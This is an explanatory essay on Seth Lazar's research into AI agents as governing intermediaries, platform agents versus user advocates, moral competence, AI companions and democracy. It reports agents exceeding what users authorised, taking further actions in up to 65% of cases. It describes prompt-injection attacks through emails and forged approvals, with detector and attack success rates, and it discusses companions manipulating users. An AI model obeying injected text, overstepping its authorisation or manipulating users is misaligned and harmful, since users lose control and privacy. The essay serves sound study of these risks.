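# Seth Lazar on AI Agents, Delegation and Digital Society

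## AI agents as intermediaries that govern their users

Seth Lazar is a political philosopher at Johns Hopkins University and the Australian National University, and the founding director of the MINT Lab, where philosophers and computer scientists study AI together. Since 2024 he has studied, often with co-authors, what happens to personal autonomy and democracy when AI agents mediate everything people do online.

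A language model agent (AI agent) is a system in which a language model directs software tools and takes sequences of actions towards a goal with little supervision. On its own, the model only turns a prompt into text, and it has no memory outside the prompt. But that text can include code that calls other programs, which models have learned to write from human examples. As Lazar explained in *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), a model with the right training can identify when calling another program would help, process the result, and then repeat the call or try something else. For example, a model that is likely to get a long multiplication wrong can use a calculator.

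Developers build an agent by giving a model a browser or an inbox to take in information, program calls to act, an external store to serve as memory, and routines for planning a task and checking each step. When someone asks an agent for a cheap train ticket, it searches, reads the fares, repeats the search for another date, and then books. An agent's principal is the person or group on whose behalf it acts. Here the principal is the person who asked for the ticket, who sees the ticket but not the steps the agent took to get it.

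### Power that works from the inside

Lazar's theory of such systems began with platforms. He set it out in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025), an article in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. Its preprint, *Lecture I* (2024), grew out of a Tanner Lecture he gave at Stanford in 2023. The theory's basic unit is the algorithmic intermediary, a computational system that stands between people, or between people and services, and shapes what they can do with each other. Examples include social networks, search engines and online marketplaces. Lazar also includes email filters, software that monitors warehouse workers, and Aladdin, the investment platform of the asset manager BlackRock. A statistical model that advises a judge on bail does not count, because people don't deal with each other through it.

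Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. Law mostly exercises this power from outside people's relationships. Adapting an image from John Dewey, Lazar compares the way law directs social life to the way banks direct a river. People deal with each other as they please within those limits, and they can break the law if they are willing to risk the penalty. An intermediary shapes a relationship from inside, because people can interact through it only in the ways its designers built. Lazar gives the example of Meta's virtual world Horizons, where Meta could have told users not to grope one another's avatars but instead made it impossible by putting a boundary around each avatar that others cannot cross.

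This is why Lazar speaks of governing power, the power to make, apply and enforce rules that others must in practice follow. Meta chose a norm, and its software applied and enforced it at once, without anyone having to obey. Lazar distinguishes governing from other uses of power, so a system that blocks copyright infringement governs, but one that targets a user with an advertisement only influences.

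Chatbots already govern in this sense. Lazar points out that the real target of alignment training, which AI companies usually present as a way to control the model, is the user, who can no longer get instructions for a bomb from it. The companies also leave much of the rule-making to the model. The first "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude was a list of principles against which the model ranked its own drafts. It drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and it set no order of priority, so the model had to work out the trade-offs. Anthropic had a new constitution by January 2026, so the detail about Apple is out of date, but a model will still have to do some interpretation of any list of principles written in ordinary language.

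Lazar does not want to abolish this power, because people will not give up the services and somebody has to stop users from preying on each other. He judges it by what it is for, how its holders use it, and who holds it. Good ends are not enough, because a benevolent ruler whom nobody can check still ranks above everyone else and leaves them exposed to the ruler's mistakes. So he also wants proper procedures (rules that people can know, consistent application, someone accountable for errors, room to resist) and proper authority, which he derives from democratic authorisation by the people subject to the power. For example, he finds the decisions of Facebook's Oversight Board often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but denies that it has authority to govern, because the company created it unilaterally.

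Law meets some of these demands as a side effect of how it works. Rulers have to publish laws because people can't follow rules they don't know, and people can always break a law in protest. Rules enforced through software design can work without being public or breakable. Lazar imagines a virtual city called Pre-Emptopolis, where every forbidden act is impossible. Its rulers could keep the rules secret and vary them from one resident to the next, and no resident could protest by breaking them.

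The philosopher Renée Jørgensen, in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (2023), accepts that design choices are governance but doubts that the power is as new or as complete as this suggests. Some options, such as marrying or holding a credit account, exist only because a social practice defines them. Whoever controls the practice can remove these options, through law as easily as through software. She notes that American women were not eligible for credit in their own name until 1974. General-purpose options such as speech are much harder to close off. In 2022, for example, Chinese protesters got past online censors by posting long blocks of text that repeated the characters for "good" and "yes".

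Lazar concedes in the 2024 version of his essay that the contrast with law is one of degree, but Jørgensen's distinction is still useful for agents. A company that gives its agent no means of paying at a rival's shop has removed that option outright, whereas one that trains its agent to refuse certain requests has added a filter that determined users will find ways to talk their way around.

### A lawyer, a marketplace and a shopping agent

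How much this should worry a user depends on the intermediary. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, the legal scholar Noam Kolt and Lazar place intermediaries on three scales: whether the intermediary represents one principal or goes back and forth between several, whether it advances the principal's interests or someone else's, and how far it constitutes the relationship by determining what the parties can do within it.

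Suppose a woman hires a lawyer to review her purchase of a used car. The lawyer represents only her, owes her loyalty, and charges a fee she can see. She and the seller can still call each other, and the lawyer influences little beyond the contract.

An online marketplace's software mediates between buyers and sellers. The company behind it takes a cut, collects data on both sides and can rank its favourites first. It also has more control than any lawyer could over how the two sides meet. Kapoor and colleagues note that eBay detects and prohibits users' attempts to swap contact details, which would let them trade without eBay.

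Now she sends a shopping agent. Whether it represents her, and whose interests it serves, depends on who built it and on what terms. It might bargain for her alone, or its maker might also sell placement to dealers. In either case the agent shapes the relationship, because she knows the market through its report, and a car it leaves out is effectively unavailable to her. Even a perfectly loyal agent would therefore shape her purchase more than the lawyer does, since its loyalty doesn't determine how much of the decision she has handed over.

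Kapoor and colleagues describe today's platforms as self-interested intermediaries that constitute the relationships they mediate. They expect companies to build agents that work the same way, which they call platform agents, unless others build agent advocates, which answer only to their users.

### The universal intermediary

The shopping agent matters more if it also reads the buyer's mail, books her travel and picks her news. Lazar uses the term "universal intermediary" for an agent through which a user conducts most or all digital activity. Such an agent is attractive because users would say what they want in ordinary words, and making software would no longer require a programmer.

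In 2024 Lazar thought one security flaw ruled such agents out for the time being. A language model does not clearly separate commands from the data it reads, so a stranger can hide a command in an email. The agent that sorts the inbox may then forward all the user's private mail to that stranger. Requiring the user to approve every action reduces the danger but also removes most of the benefit.

If engineers got past this, Lazar saw two possible futures. Companies might run the universal intermediaries, and whoever set an agent's behaviour would then govern nearly everything its user did with a computer. Or capable models might run on users' own machines, fully under their control, so that people could govern their own interactions with digital technology without a private company in the middle. He added that this kind of self-government would not be enough, because people must also coordinate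 with one another.

On Lazar's premises, running an agent at home offers only a limited escape from being governed by it. If training puts norms into a model, users download those norms with it. They do gain the chance to change them, and *Frontier AI Ethics* notes how easily researchers removed the alignment of even GPT-4 with further training. Few people will do that themselves. Most would choose among versions that someone else has tuned, and the same ease of tuning lets others remove protections against misuse.

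### Can an assistant govern someone who can switch it off?

If users can turn an assistant off or switch to a competitor's the same day, it has little power over them, and its refusals look more like terms of service than government.

Lazar considers this objection for platforms, calling it "ease of exit". He replies that staying counts as consent only if there is a reasonable alternative, and an alternative is reasonable only if it is decently governed, so anyone who defends exit still has to say what decent governance is. Individual consent also cannot settle matters where everyone's choices affect everyone else, because one person's refusal changes nothing if enough others accept a platform's terms. Finally, telling people to "take it or leave it" does not treat them as equals, and people whose only option is to leave are not making decisions together.

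These replies apply to some agents better than others. The point about spillovers is strong for a social network, which is useless to a member whose friends are elsewhere, but much weaker for an assistant that sorts one person's mail. The point about equality is too broad on its own, since it would also require a café to let its customers vote on the menu. Lazar's account of stakes addresses this by making the standards stricter as a power grows in degree, in scope (how many of a person's choices it reaches) and in concentration in a few hands. An agent that only orders groceries is low in scope and probably in degree, while a universal intermediary has enormous scope by definition.

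A better argument that agents govern their users starts from how hard it is to leave one. Kapoor and colleagues expect an agent to learn about its user over years, which would put any rival at a disadvantage, and they point out that OpenAI already lets ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. It is also hard to know when to leave. People who distrust a search engine can compare its results with those from elsewhere, but people who delegate the search to an agent never see the sellers it skipped, so they have no reason to stop using it.

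Lazar's distinction between influencing and governing complicates the argument. An agent that steers the car buyer towards a sponsored model influences her, as an advertisement does, while one that refuses to help her buy a radar detector governs her. Much of the worry about commercial agents is about influence, but the demand for democratic authority applies to governing power. The central step therefore seems to hold, but in a limited form. A replaceable assistant governs its user a little, wherever its makers have fixed what it will not do, and that supports only modest demands for legitimacy. Those demands grow as agents take over more of a person's dealings and become harder to leave. How far that will go is partly an empirical question.

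### Anticipatory ethics and the risk of catastrophe

Lazar (2025), in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, accepts much of what critics say about the poor record of predicting technology. Some writers expected recommendation algorithms to seal everyone into echo chambers, and others expected synthetic content to destroy democratic institutions on its own, but events turned out to be more complicated. Lazar therefore doesn't try to forecast the net outcome. His method, called anticipatory ethics, is to take a feature of some plausible extension of today's AI, hold the surrounding society roughly fixed, and ask which harms or benefits that feature makes more or less likely. For example, agents extend the reach of whoever controls them, and large platform companies dominate the economy they will enter, so agents will tend to concentrate power. Identifying this tendency doesn't require predicting the overall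 outcome, and designers and legislators can work against it.

Lazar's main example is bias in machine learning. Researchers warned early that automated decisions would discriminate against disadvantaged minorities. The harm so far has been smaller than readers of that research might have feared, and Lazar credits the warnings. He may be right, but the same would be true if the warnings had been exaggerated, and he gives no evidence to distinguish the two explanations. His method is also hard to prove wrong because it makes no overall prediction.

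Lazar's view of catastrophic risk has changed more than his method has. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, he described a field split between critics of present harms, who saw generative AI as an extension of existing digital exploitation, and people who feared that its successors would wipe out humanity. He thought the critics had a strong empirical case. He found the fear of extinction more speculative, since it often rested on a priori claims that machine intelligence has no upper limit, and he thought the more outlandish scenarios were hard to believe without some further scientific advance. Still, he took seriously the prospect of agents that attack computer networks on their own, and the MINT Lab lists three talks he gave on catastrophic AI risk in the first half of 2024. But he focused his work between these two concerns, on what agents would do to society over the next five to ten years.

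In April 2025 Lazar still accused much of existential-risk theory of technological determinism, though he saw a "non-trivial prospect" of truly transformative AI within a decade. He is blunter in his 2026 slides, *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, where he tells his audience that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might kill everyone and that they should not downplay the possibility because it seems like science fiction. He also calls it "not remotely plausible" to describe AI as an intrinsically normal technology. "AI as a Normal Technology" is the title of a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor, Lazar's co-author on agents. The disagreement is narrower than the wording suggests, because Lazar adds that social and human factors will help determine what AI does to society.

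Lazar's tone changed as the systems became more capable. In 2024 he judged that language models planned too poorly to run reliable agents without supervision in high-stakes settings. In the 2026 slides he says that the best models can already do a significant proportion of computer-based work, and that AGI in the behavioural sense is very close. His research question is still "What if AGI doesn't kill us all?" He regards the governance side of preventing extinction as mostly a matter of implementation and political will, feasible but likely to go wrong, and not very interesting for a philosopher. He makes an exception for technical alignment.

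Taking the risk of extinction seriously makes Lazar's other project harder. The natural response to a very dangerous technology is to let only a few people or organizations control it, and Lazar acknowledges that this might avert the worst risks while badly damaging liberal democratic values. Agents that run on everyone's own machine, outside any company's control, would instead distribute the technology widely.

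## Agents that serve platforms and agents that serve users

Kapoor and colleagues want agents spread widely in roughly this way. Their argument depends on the contrast between platform agents, which serve the companies that control them, and agent advocates, which act only for their users. Most real products will fall in between. They argue that platform agents will make four existing harms worse and that agent advocates could reduce all four.

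### Why platform agents are the default

The forecast rests on the incentives of Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. These companies already have users, so they don't need to find an audience for a new agent, and they can train it on records of how those users work. They have spent billions on AI models and want a return. Some may build agents mainly to stop a rival's agent from coming between them and their customers. They can also buy or undercut a small developer that threatens them.

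Kapoor and colleagues think agents also give challengers an unusually good chance of displacing today's platform companies. But OpenAI and xAI want to become platforms themselves, so they might replace those companies and keep the same business model.

The forecast could still be wrong. Shops and news sites might block the agents, companies might keep them for internal work, or agents might prove too unreliable and expensive to sell widely. The last possibility looked more serious in 2025 than it does now. Kapoor and colleagues reply that even part of the risk justifies promoting the alternative. Their argument is harder to accept because they think the alternative needs public computing power and new regulation.

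### Four harms and four remedies

Kapoor and colleagues worry about surveillance mainly because it lets companies steer people against their own interests. Today's targeting works on crowds. An advertisement that changes the mind of one viewer in a thousand produces ten thousand sales if ten million people see it, yet any given viewer is almost certain to be unaffected. In earlier work with the philosopher Claire Benn, Lazar called this "stochastic manipulation".

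An agent that has read someone's mail for years can tailor its persuasion to her instead of relying on what works on the average person. It may have learned that she gives in when she is tired and trusts her sister's opinion. It can choose its argument and timing accordingly, see how she reacts, and try something else. Each attempt is much more likely to work, and she has good reason to trust the agent making it.

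There is little evidence for this prediction. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which writing assistants that favoured one opinion affected their users' views. The experiment supports the claim that software can influence people through wording, but it doesn't show that intimate knowledge of them makes the influence stronger.

An advocate would keep its user's data on her own machine or in an encrypted private cloud. It could also visit platforms for her, bring back what she wanted without the advertising, and block attempts to track her. It would still hold an intimate profile of her, so she would be safer only if she really controlled the advocate.

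Platforms also rig markets, for example by ranking their own products first. People can sometimes get around this by doing their own research, or by arranging a second stay with an Airbnb host directly. They will have fewer chances to do this once an agent does all the searching. A company can also design its services to work best with its own agent, which adds to the lock-in.

If the buyer and the seller each had an advocate, the two agents could negotiate directly. They would still need a service to find each other, but they could monitor it for predatory behaviour and switch to another more readily than a person would. Advocates could also combine the feeds of several social networks, or run one group chat across rival messaging apps. A user would then no longer have to join the same network as her friends.

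The third harm is control of attention. People now get their news from several sources, so they see some variety whatever any one platform does. A platform agent that browsed for them would choose what they saw and how to present it, and could express approval or disapproval of their tastes. An advocate would leave these choices to the user. It could also change how she pays for what she reads, by looking at an article, judging whether it was worth the price, and provably forgetting it if it wasn't.

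The fourth harm is rule enforcement. An agent involved in everything its users do could monitor all of it and block whatever its maker disallowed. Kapoor and colleagues answer that people who deal with each other through their own representatives are not exposed to the arbitrary power of a go-between. This arrangement removes the platform's rules, but users are still subject to the norms that come with the model their advocate runs on.

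### A feed that asks

Lazar has worked out the attention remedy in the most detail, for content recommendation. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) compare today's feeds with ones that agents could assemble. The journal *Inquiry* published a version of the paper in 2025 as *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*.

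A large platform's recommender first retrieves candidate posts using simple rules of thumb. A more complex model then scores each post, mostly by predicting whether the user will click, like or linger. A last step reorders the results, for example to keep one topic from filling the screen. The system estimates what a post is like from the people who engage with it, and what a user likes from other people who behave similarly. It therefore needs constant tracking, and it works best for whichever company can track the most people.

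The feed also learns the wrong preferences. Lazar and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, which people show by choosing among the options they notice, from considered preferences, which they would act on with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. Someone who hates angry arguments may still click on one every night, and the feed will respond to each click by showing them more.

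An agent built on a language model can read the posts themselves and ask the user what she wants to see. She might ask for local news, new papers in her field and her friends' photographs, and nothing more about a politician she can't stand. The agent writes this down in plain language that she can read and correct. It records what it has shown her, gathers items from across the web, and ranks them by her stated wishes. She can ask why a post appeared and overrule the agent's choice. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar compares existing recommenders to vampires, which must feed on the living, because they need fresh behavioural data. He compares language models to engines that burn fossil fuel, because they have already been trained and don't need that data.

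Lazar and colleagues cite research in which written preference profiles performed about as well as matrix factorisation, a standard way to infer tastes from past ratings. This is encouraging, though the systems that large platforms run are harder to match. They also admit that evidence is mixed on whether recommenders cause the public sphere's problems, so they claim only that agents would reduce surveillance, concentrated power, crude inference from behaviour, and loss of control over one's attention.

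Their least satisfying reply is to the worry that users won't make the effort. Few people use the controls that feeds already offer, and many may not want to discuss their values with software. Lazar and colleagues say there is "no easy solution" and leave the problem to interface designers. If most users tell the agent little, it will again have to guess from their behaviour or use defaults that someone else chose.

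These defaults matter because Lazar suggests that such agents, which he calls Attention Guardians, could be "modestly paternalistic" if they are transparent about it. This can be compatible with user control. If a user asks her agent to hide celebrity gossip after midnight, even if she later begs for it, the agent is enforcing her own decision when it refuses.

The idea that an agent serves its user fits less well when the agent relies on what she would want with more information and self-control. She has never stated those preferences, so the agent's designer must decide how to estimate them. Lazar and colleagues also want the agent to represent "relevant societal values", such as support for democratic debate, which the user may not share. Transparency lets her see that the agent is steering her, but she controls it only if she can also turn the steering off. If the agent refused to let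 her do so, it would be governing her, even if its reasons were good.

### Convenience and profit

Users may prefer platform agents. Kapoor and colleagues accept that large companies have more data, computing power, engineering talent and security expertise, and that hundreds of millions of people already use platform-run chatbots although alternatives exist. Their reply, that society should move as far towards advocates as it safely can, doesn't explain why anyone would switch. They argue more persuasively that advocates could offer conveniences that platforms won't, such as a single feed drawn from competing networks.

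Companies that make advocates would have the same profit motive as other companies. A start-up might win users with a loyal agent and later sell placement to advertisers. Kapoor and colleagues concede this, and they also concede that earlier attempts to decentralise digital services have a poor record. They don't expect good intentions to last, so they want enforceable rules and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. They think advocates have a better chance than the earlier attempts because a small company can build one without a platform's cooperation, and it would be useful even with only one user. That is plausible as long as platforms can't block the agent.

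### Can anyone guarantee loyalty?

Even honest developers cannot guarantee that an agent will stay loyal to its user. Kapoor and colleagues say that this problem is "far from solved". The clearest example is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys commands that a stranger has hidden in what it reads. Agents that advocate for users are especially exposed, because they would regularly deal with sellers and platforms that could profit from turning them against those users.

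The usual defence against prompt injection trains a model to treat outside text as data and never as instructions. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that this can't work in general. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. The agent should act if the claim is true and refuse if it is false, but it can't tell which from the email. Rejecting all such claims would block honest requests, while accepting some would let attackers fake the kind that the agent accepts.

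To test existing defences, the researchers built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that someone had already authorised the user's assistant to act, and the other made a neutral request. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers then told agents only to summarise the emails. An ordinary Llama model wrongly sent replies in about half the cases, and a version trained to resist injection did so in more than 85%. In another experiment, an automated attacker that tailored its story to the situation succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that fell for fewer than 1% of fixed attacks.

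The impossibility argument is informal, and it applies to an agent that must decide on the spot with no way to check. An agent that can ask the department head avoids the problem, though asking causes some delay. People fall for forged approvals too, and employers deal with this by setting spending limits and requiring second signatures. So useful advocates are still possible, but they will probably need firm limits on what they may do without asking.

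Lazar and colleagues called the danger serious but "not clearly worse than today's status quo". That assessment is fair for an agent that only picks articles, but much less fair for one that can spend money. Platform agents face the same danger, so it is a reason to prefer them only to the extent that big companies are better at security.

Agents can also fail their users when no attacker is involved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that when a single message involved several requests, agents treated permission for one as permission for another in up to 65% of cases. An agent authorised to take one small step may therefore take others that its user never agreed to.

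### Why loyalty is not enough

An agent that did exactly what its user asked could still cause a lot of harm. Someone who asks a human assistant to get a table for tonight doesn't have to tell them not to invent a medical emergency to get it. Lazar earlier worried that AI would pursue a goal literally and ignore everything its designers forgot to mention. He thinks language models can help avoid this problem because they can work with moral concepts. A user can tell an agent to pursue a goal only if the downsides are reasonable, and to check back if it is unsure.

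This requires moral competence, the ability to recognise the moral reasons that apply to one's actions and to act on them. Lazar's evidence in 2024 was partly anecdotal. He told ChatGPT to imagine being a robot watching a woman with shopping bags reach for her child's hand near a car park. ChatGPT answered that it would rather carry the bags than hold the child's hand, because a stranger doing so might upset both mother and child, and that it would respect a refusal.

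Looking for better evidence, his group then surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the ethics of language models (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar 2026, *Beyond Verdicts*). All but one had the models give verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid survey workers. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Almost all used tidy stories in which the morally important facts were already picked out. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the rest.

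Snoswell and colleagues would judge a model by whether it stays within the range of reasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. They don't think models should be graded against one correct answer, because reasonable people disagree about most hard cases. None of the 69 papers checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that produced its verdict.

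In *Discerning What Matters* (2025, published in conference proceedings in 2026), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues asked six models and a group of lay people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would need to know. About 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. In the first experiment, which used twelve stories from published datasets, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four.

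The second experiment used twelve unpublished stories that contained no morally loaded language and mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than lay people at identifying what mattered, and two of those also did worse at weighing it. None of the models differed significantly from lay people in explaining their reasons or reaching a conclusion. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay people.

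The reversal is real but moderate. The statistical estimates imply that assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of relevant features to the human list about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. The human answers also had an advantage because the researchers chose the best of several for each story. The philosophers' result might mean that lay people reason as well as philosophers, or that lay assessors can't recognise expertise. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

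A newer study had more encouraging results. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 1,000 short cases, with and without distractions such as an unrelated story or chat history. Each model listed the relevant features of a case under both conditions, and the researchers measured how similar the two lists were in meaning. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The distractions often changed the number of features listed but mostly left their content the same.

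A distracted model that beats that baseline is still discussing the same case, but it may have lost the one fact that mattered most. The researchers acknowledge that a model producing generic lists would pass.

They also say that skill at analysing written cases doesn't establish competence in practice. Lazar draws the same distinction in his 2026 slides: "Understanding morality is not the same as behaving morally!" He goes further than either study by rating the models' analysis of any moral problem at expert level or better, but he adds that agents demonstrably depart from norms they understand. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), by researchers outside his group, cites a deeper doubt from Haas and colleagues (2026), that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Lazar hopes that training can turn good analysis into good conduct. An evaluator that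 reliably recognises sound moral reasoning could reward it during training, but a model might learn to produce reasoning that only looks sound.

### When the user's interests conflict with other people's

Kapoor and colleagues say that an advocate acts only in its user's interests. Lazar also wants agents to respond to moral reasons, many of which concern other people. Suppose an advocate is selling a used car for an owner who knows that the gearbox is failing. If the advocate considered only the owner's interests, it might have reason to lie to buyers about the gearbox.

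Snoswell and colleagues suggest the outline of an answer with "reasonable steerability", their term for letting users or communities steer a model within commonsense bounds. The agent could then bargain hard and keep the owner's lowest price secret, but it could not tell the buyer that the gearbox was fine. Lawyers similarly owe loyalty to their clients but may not lie to a court for them.

Other conflicts don't obviously involve lying. An agent might reserve ten appointments at a busy clinic so that its user can choose later. This hardly matters if one agent does it, but if everyone's does, nobody can get an appointment. Kapoor and colleagues concede that advocates don't solve such collective problems and may embolden fraudsters and harassers. They still call advocates a Pareto improvement (a change that makes nobody worse off), given suitable safety and governance frameworks. A fraudster's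 victims would be worse off without those frameworks, so the claim depends almost entirely on them.

An advocate of this kind takes its user's side but won't do everything that would benefit her, so somebody also has to set the commonsense bounds. If the maker sets them, the user again lives under rules she didn't choose. Unlike a platform agent's rules, these protect other people rather than the maker's revenue, but she can hold the maker to that only if she can read them.

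## What citizens can and cannot delegate in a democracy

In a democracy, people who live under rules they didn't choose can join with others to change them. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025), Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California Supreme Court justice, ask how AI agents would affect that ability. They consider agents that can do a wide range of digital tasks as well as a competent person or an expert, while people still choose the tasks and oversee the work.

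Lazar and Cuéllar define democracy by its values rather than its institutions. One value is that citizens should both participate in public decisions and delegate them. Participation lets people learn from experience, show how much they care, and keep intermediaries from diluting what they want. Delegation lets a government use expertise and divide up its work. People reasonably differ in how much politics they want in their lives, so they should have some choice between the two. The other value is the freedom that self-rule depends on, which includes free speech, free association, the vote, and living under rulers who have democratic authority.

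The paper doesn't focus on elections because so many things affect a result that it is extremely hard to isolate the contribution of one technology. A tool that helps one party this year will also help its rival next time, and changing anyone's vote is very difficult. A country can also keep holding elections while its citizens lose control of much else.

### Pressures that agents could worsen

Lazar and Cuéllar start with trends that already weaken democracies. Voters tend to avoid risks when their prospects are improving, but those who feel they are losing out may gamble on a leader who promises magical solutions and attacks democratic freedoms. After much of American manufacturing moved to China, unemployment took over a decade to come back down, and the resentment helped such leaders. Agents that do white-collar work could cause similar unemployment and resentment, even if new jobs eventually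 appear.

Agents could also make public debate worse. A bot that posts a false claim will be able to defend it with arguments and sources, and people who can't tell whether they are talking to a person may stop talking. Agents would also help elected leaders who practice autocratic legalism, which means using legal tools to make courts and other institutions meant to check them approve whatever they do. An agent could search a state's surveillance records for dissenters and then take action against them.

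The paper gives figures for one pressure on democracy, corporate power. American employers spend over $12.5 trillion a year on wages and salaries. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta had a combined revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. If these five companies captured about a sixth of the wage bill by selling agents, they would double their revenue. Lazar and Cuéllar think that democracy already struggles with companies of today's size and could not function alongside special interests twice that size.

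They offer the calculation only to indicate scale, and it leaves out the price of an agent. Employers replace workers to save money, and competing developers will undercut each other. If an agent cost a tenth of the wage it replaced, replacing every worker in the country would bring in $1.25 trillion, about 60% of the five companies' revenue. Some of that would go to newer companies such as OpenAI, and some would pay for running the agents. On the other hand, the five companies sell worldwide, and the wage figure covers only the United States.

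There is also a tension within the paper, because Lazar and Cuéllar later argue that agents will be cheap. Cheap agents would help citizens, but AI companies would then capture much less of the money that now goes to wages. Both predictions could come true if the companies made their money by controlling access to customers rather than by selling the agents' work. The threat to democracy would then come more from platform agents than from lost wages.

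### Companions and manipulation

AI companions, which people treat as friends or partners, are a newer threat. Lazar and Cuéllar worry that they could undermine cognitive autonomy, people's capacity to shape their beliefs and actions in ways they would endorse under good conditions for reflection. A friend threatens this capacity by secretly steering someone, but not by arguing openly.

Their argument starts from the weakness of earlier persuasive technology. They think targeted advertising has had small effects because it delivers messages without building a relationship. People form beliefs and values partly by listening to those they trust and whose approval they want, so a relationship gives a manipulator much more influence. Until now, propagandists could not build such relationships with a million voters, because winning each person's trust takes a long time and may fail. An AI companion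 can do this at almost no extra cost per person.

A manipulator could start a relationship personally and then leave an AI companion to maintain it, or could have the companion pose as a human from the beginning. The hardest case to guard against starts without deception. A woman knowingly befriends an AI companion, and two years later somebody buys the company that runs it. The new owner can then use the companion, with its record of what frightens her, to move her gradually towards a political cause.

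People do become attached to such systems. In the randomised study *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), relationship-seeking AI increased every measure of attachment, with the largest effect when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking. The AI's appeal declined over time while users' attachment grew. The researchers note that the same pattern occurs in healthy human relationships.

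The interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) are more worrying. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. When another woman's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious it was to her. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companions engage people's urge to care for others as well as their need for comfort.

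Whether an AI companion could turn attachment into political influence is a separate question, but short conversations with AI can get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to British adults for about seven minutes and urge them to sign a real petition. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, this raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The researchers paid everyone to take part and note that it may be hard to get people to have such conversations otherwise.

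Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied conditions closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different conditions for another eight. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally, which shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Some users of the ordinary version had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which shifted their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

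The covert version raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of its users. Users whose habits gave it more chances to raise the subject heard over twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded, so infrequency wasn't the whole problem. Users also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

These results count against the idea that a familiar assistant can quietly change people's politics, but neither experiment tested companions. Velez and colleagues' participants had also used the assistant for only about a month when the persuasion began, and they knew they were in a study. Both teams found that the main obstacle was getting people to have a persuasive conversation. Companions have partly overcome it because their users already choose to talk to them. A companion that kept bringing up tax policy would still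 risk annoying its user, but it might have more success asking a lonely user to attend a rally for a cause she already supports.

### Officials who can refuse orders

Lazar and Cuéllar also worry about agents that are too obedient. Suppose a president orders the tax agency to audit every journalist who criticises the government. The order passes through lawyers, managers and auditors, any of whom might refuse, delay, resign or call a newspaper. They may have no formal veto, but the president can't do ten thousand audits alone. If agents do the audits, the president needs only a few people to instruct them. Lazar and Cuéllar extend the point to the armed forces, and compare a state that runs this way to an exoskeleton worn by its leader.

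They consider building a conscience into agents so that the agents could refuse such orders, but note that developers don't do this by default and that it has its own risks. Today's models do refuse some requests. But when one model replaces ten thousand officials, the power to refuse that those officials shared passes to whoever writes the model's rules for refusing. A government could also take an open-weight model and train it not to refuse.

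Resistance by officials isn't always good for democracy. Civil servants who dislike a lawful policy can obstruct it even when voters elected the government to carry it out. An AI agent that did the same would give its developer a say over public policy that nobody voted for. The case for refusal is much clearer when an order is illegal. The law could preserve officials' ability to refuse such orders by requiring named officials to approve any action that uses force or takes away someone's rights, and by protecting those who decline. Requiring approval would slow decisions down, and officials who approve thousands of recommendations a day may stop reading them.

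Efficient administration has democratic value too. Lazar and Cuéllar point out that agents could help detect favouritism and self-dealing by officials. Lazar goes further in his 2026 slides, saying that many democratic concerns about AI would dissipate if governments used it to massively improve bureaucracy and services. Better services might make voters less angry, but they would not stop the audits.

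### Help for people who take part

Lazar and Cuéllar think agents could strengthen democracy in three ways, one of which is as "cognitive prosthetics" that help people act on their considered preferences. Someone who has decided to oppose a new road could ask an agent for the planning documents and the deadline for objections, while someone who is undecided could ask for the best arguments on each side. The undecided person gives the agent more influence over her, so it matters more to her who controls it.

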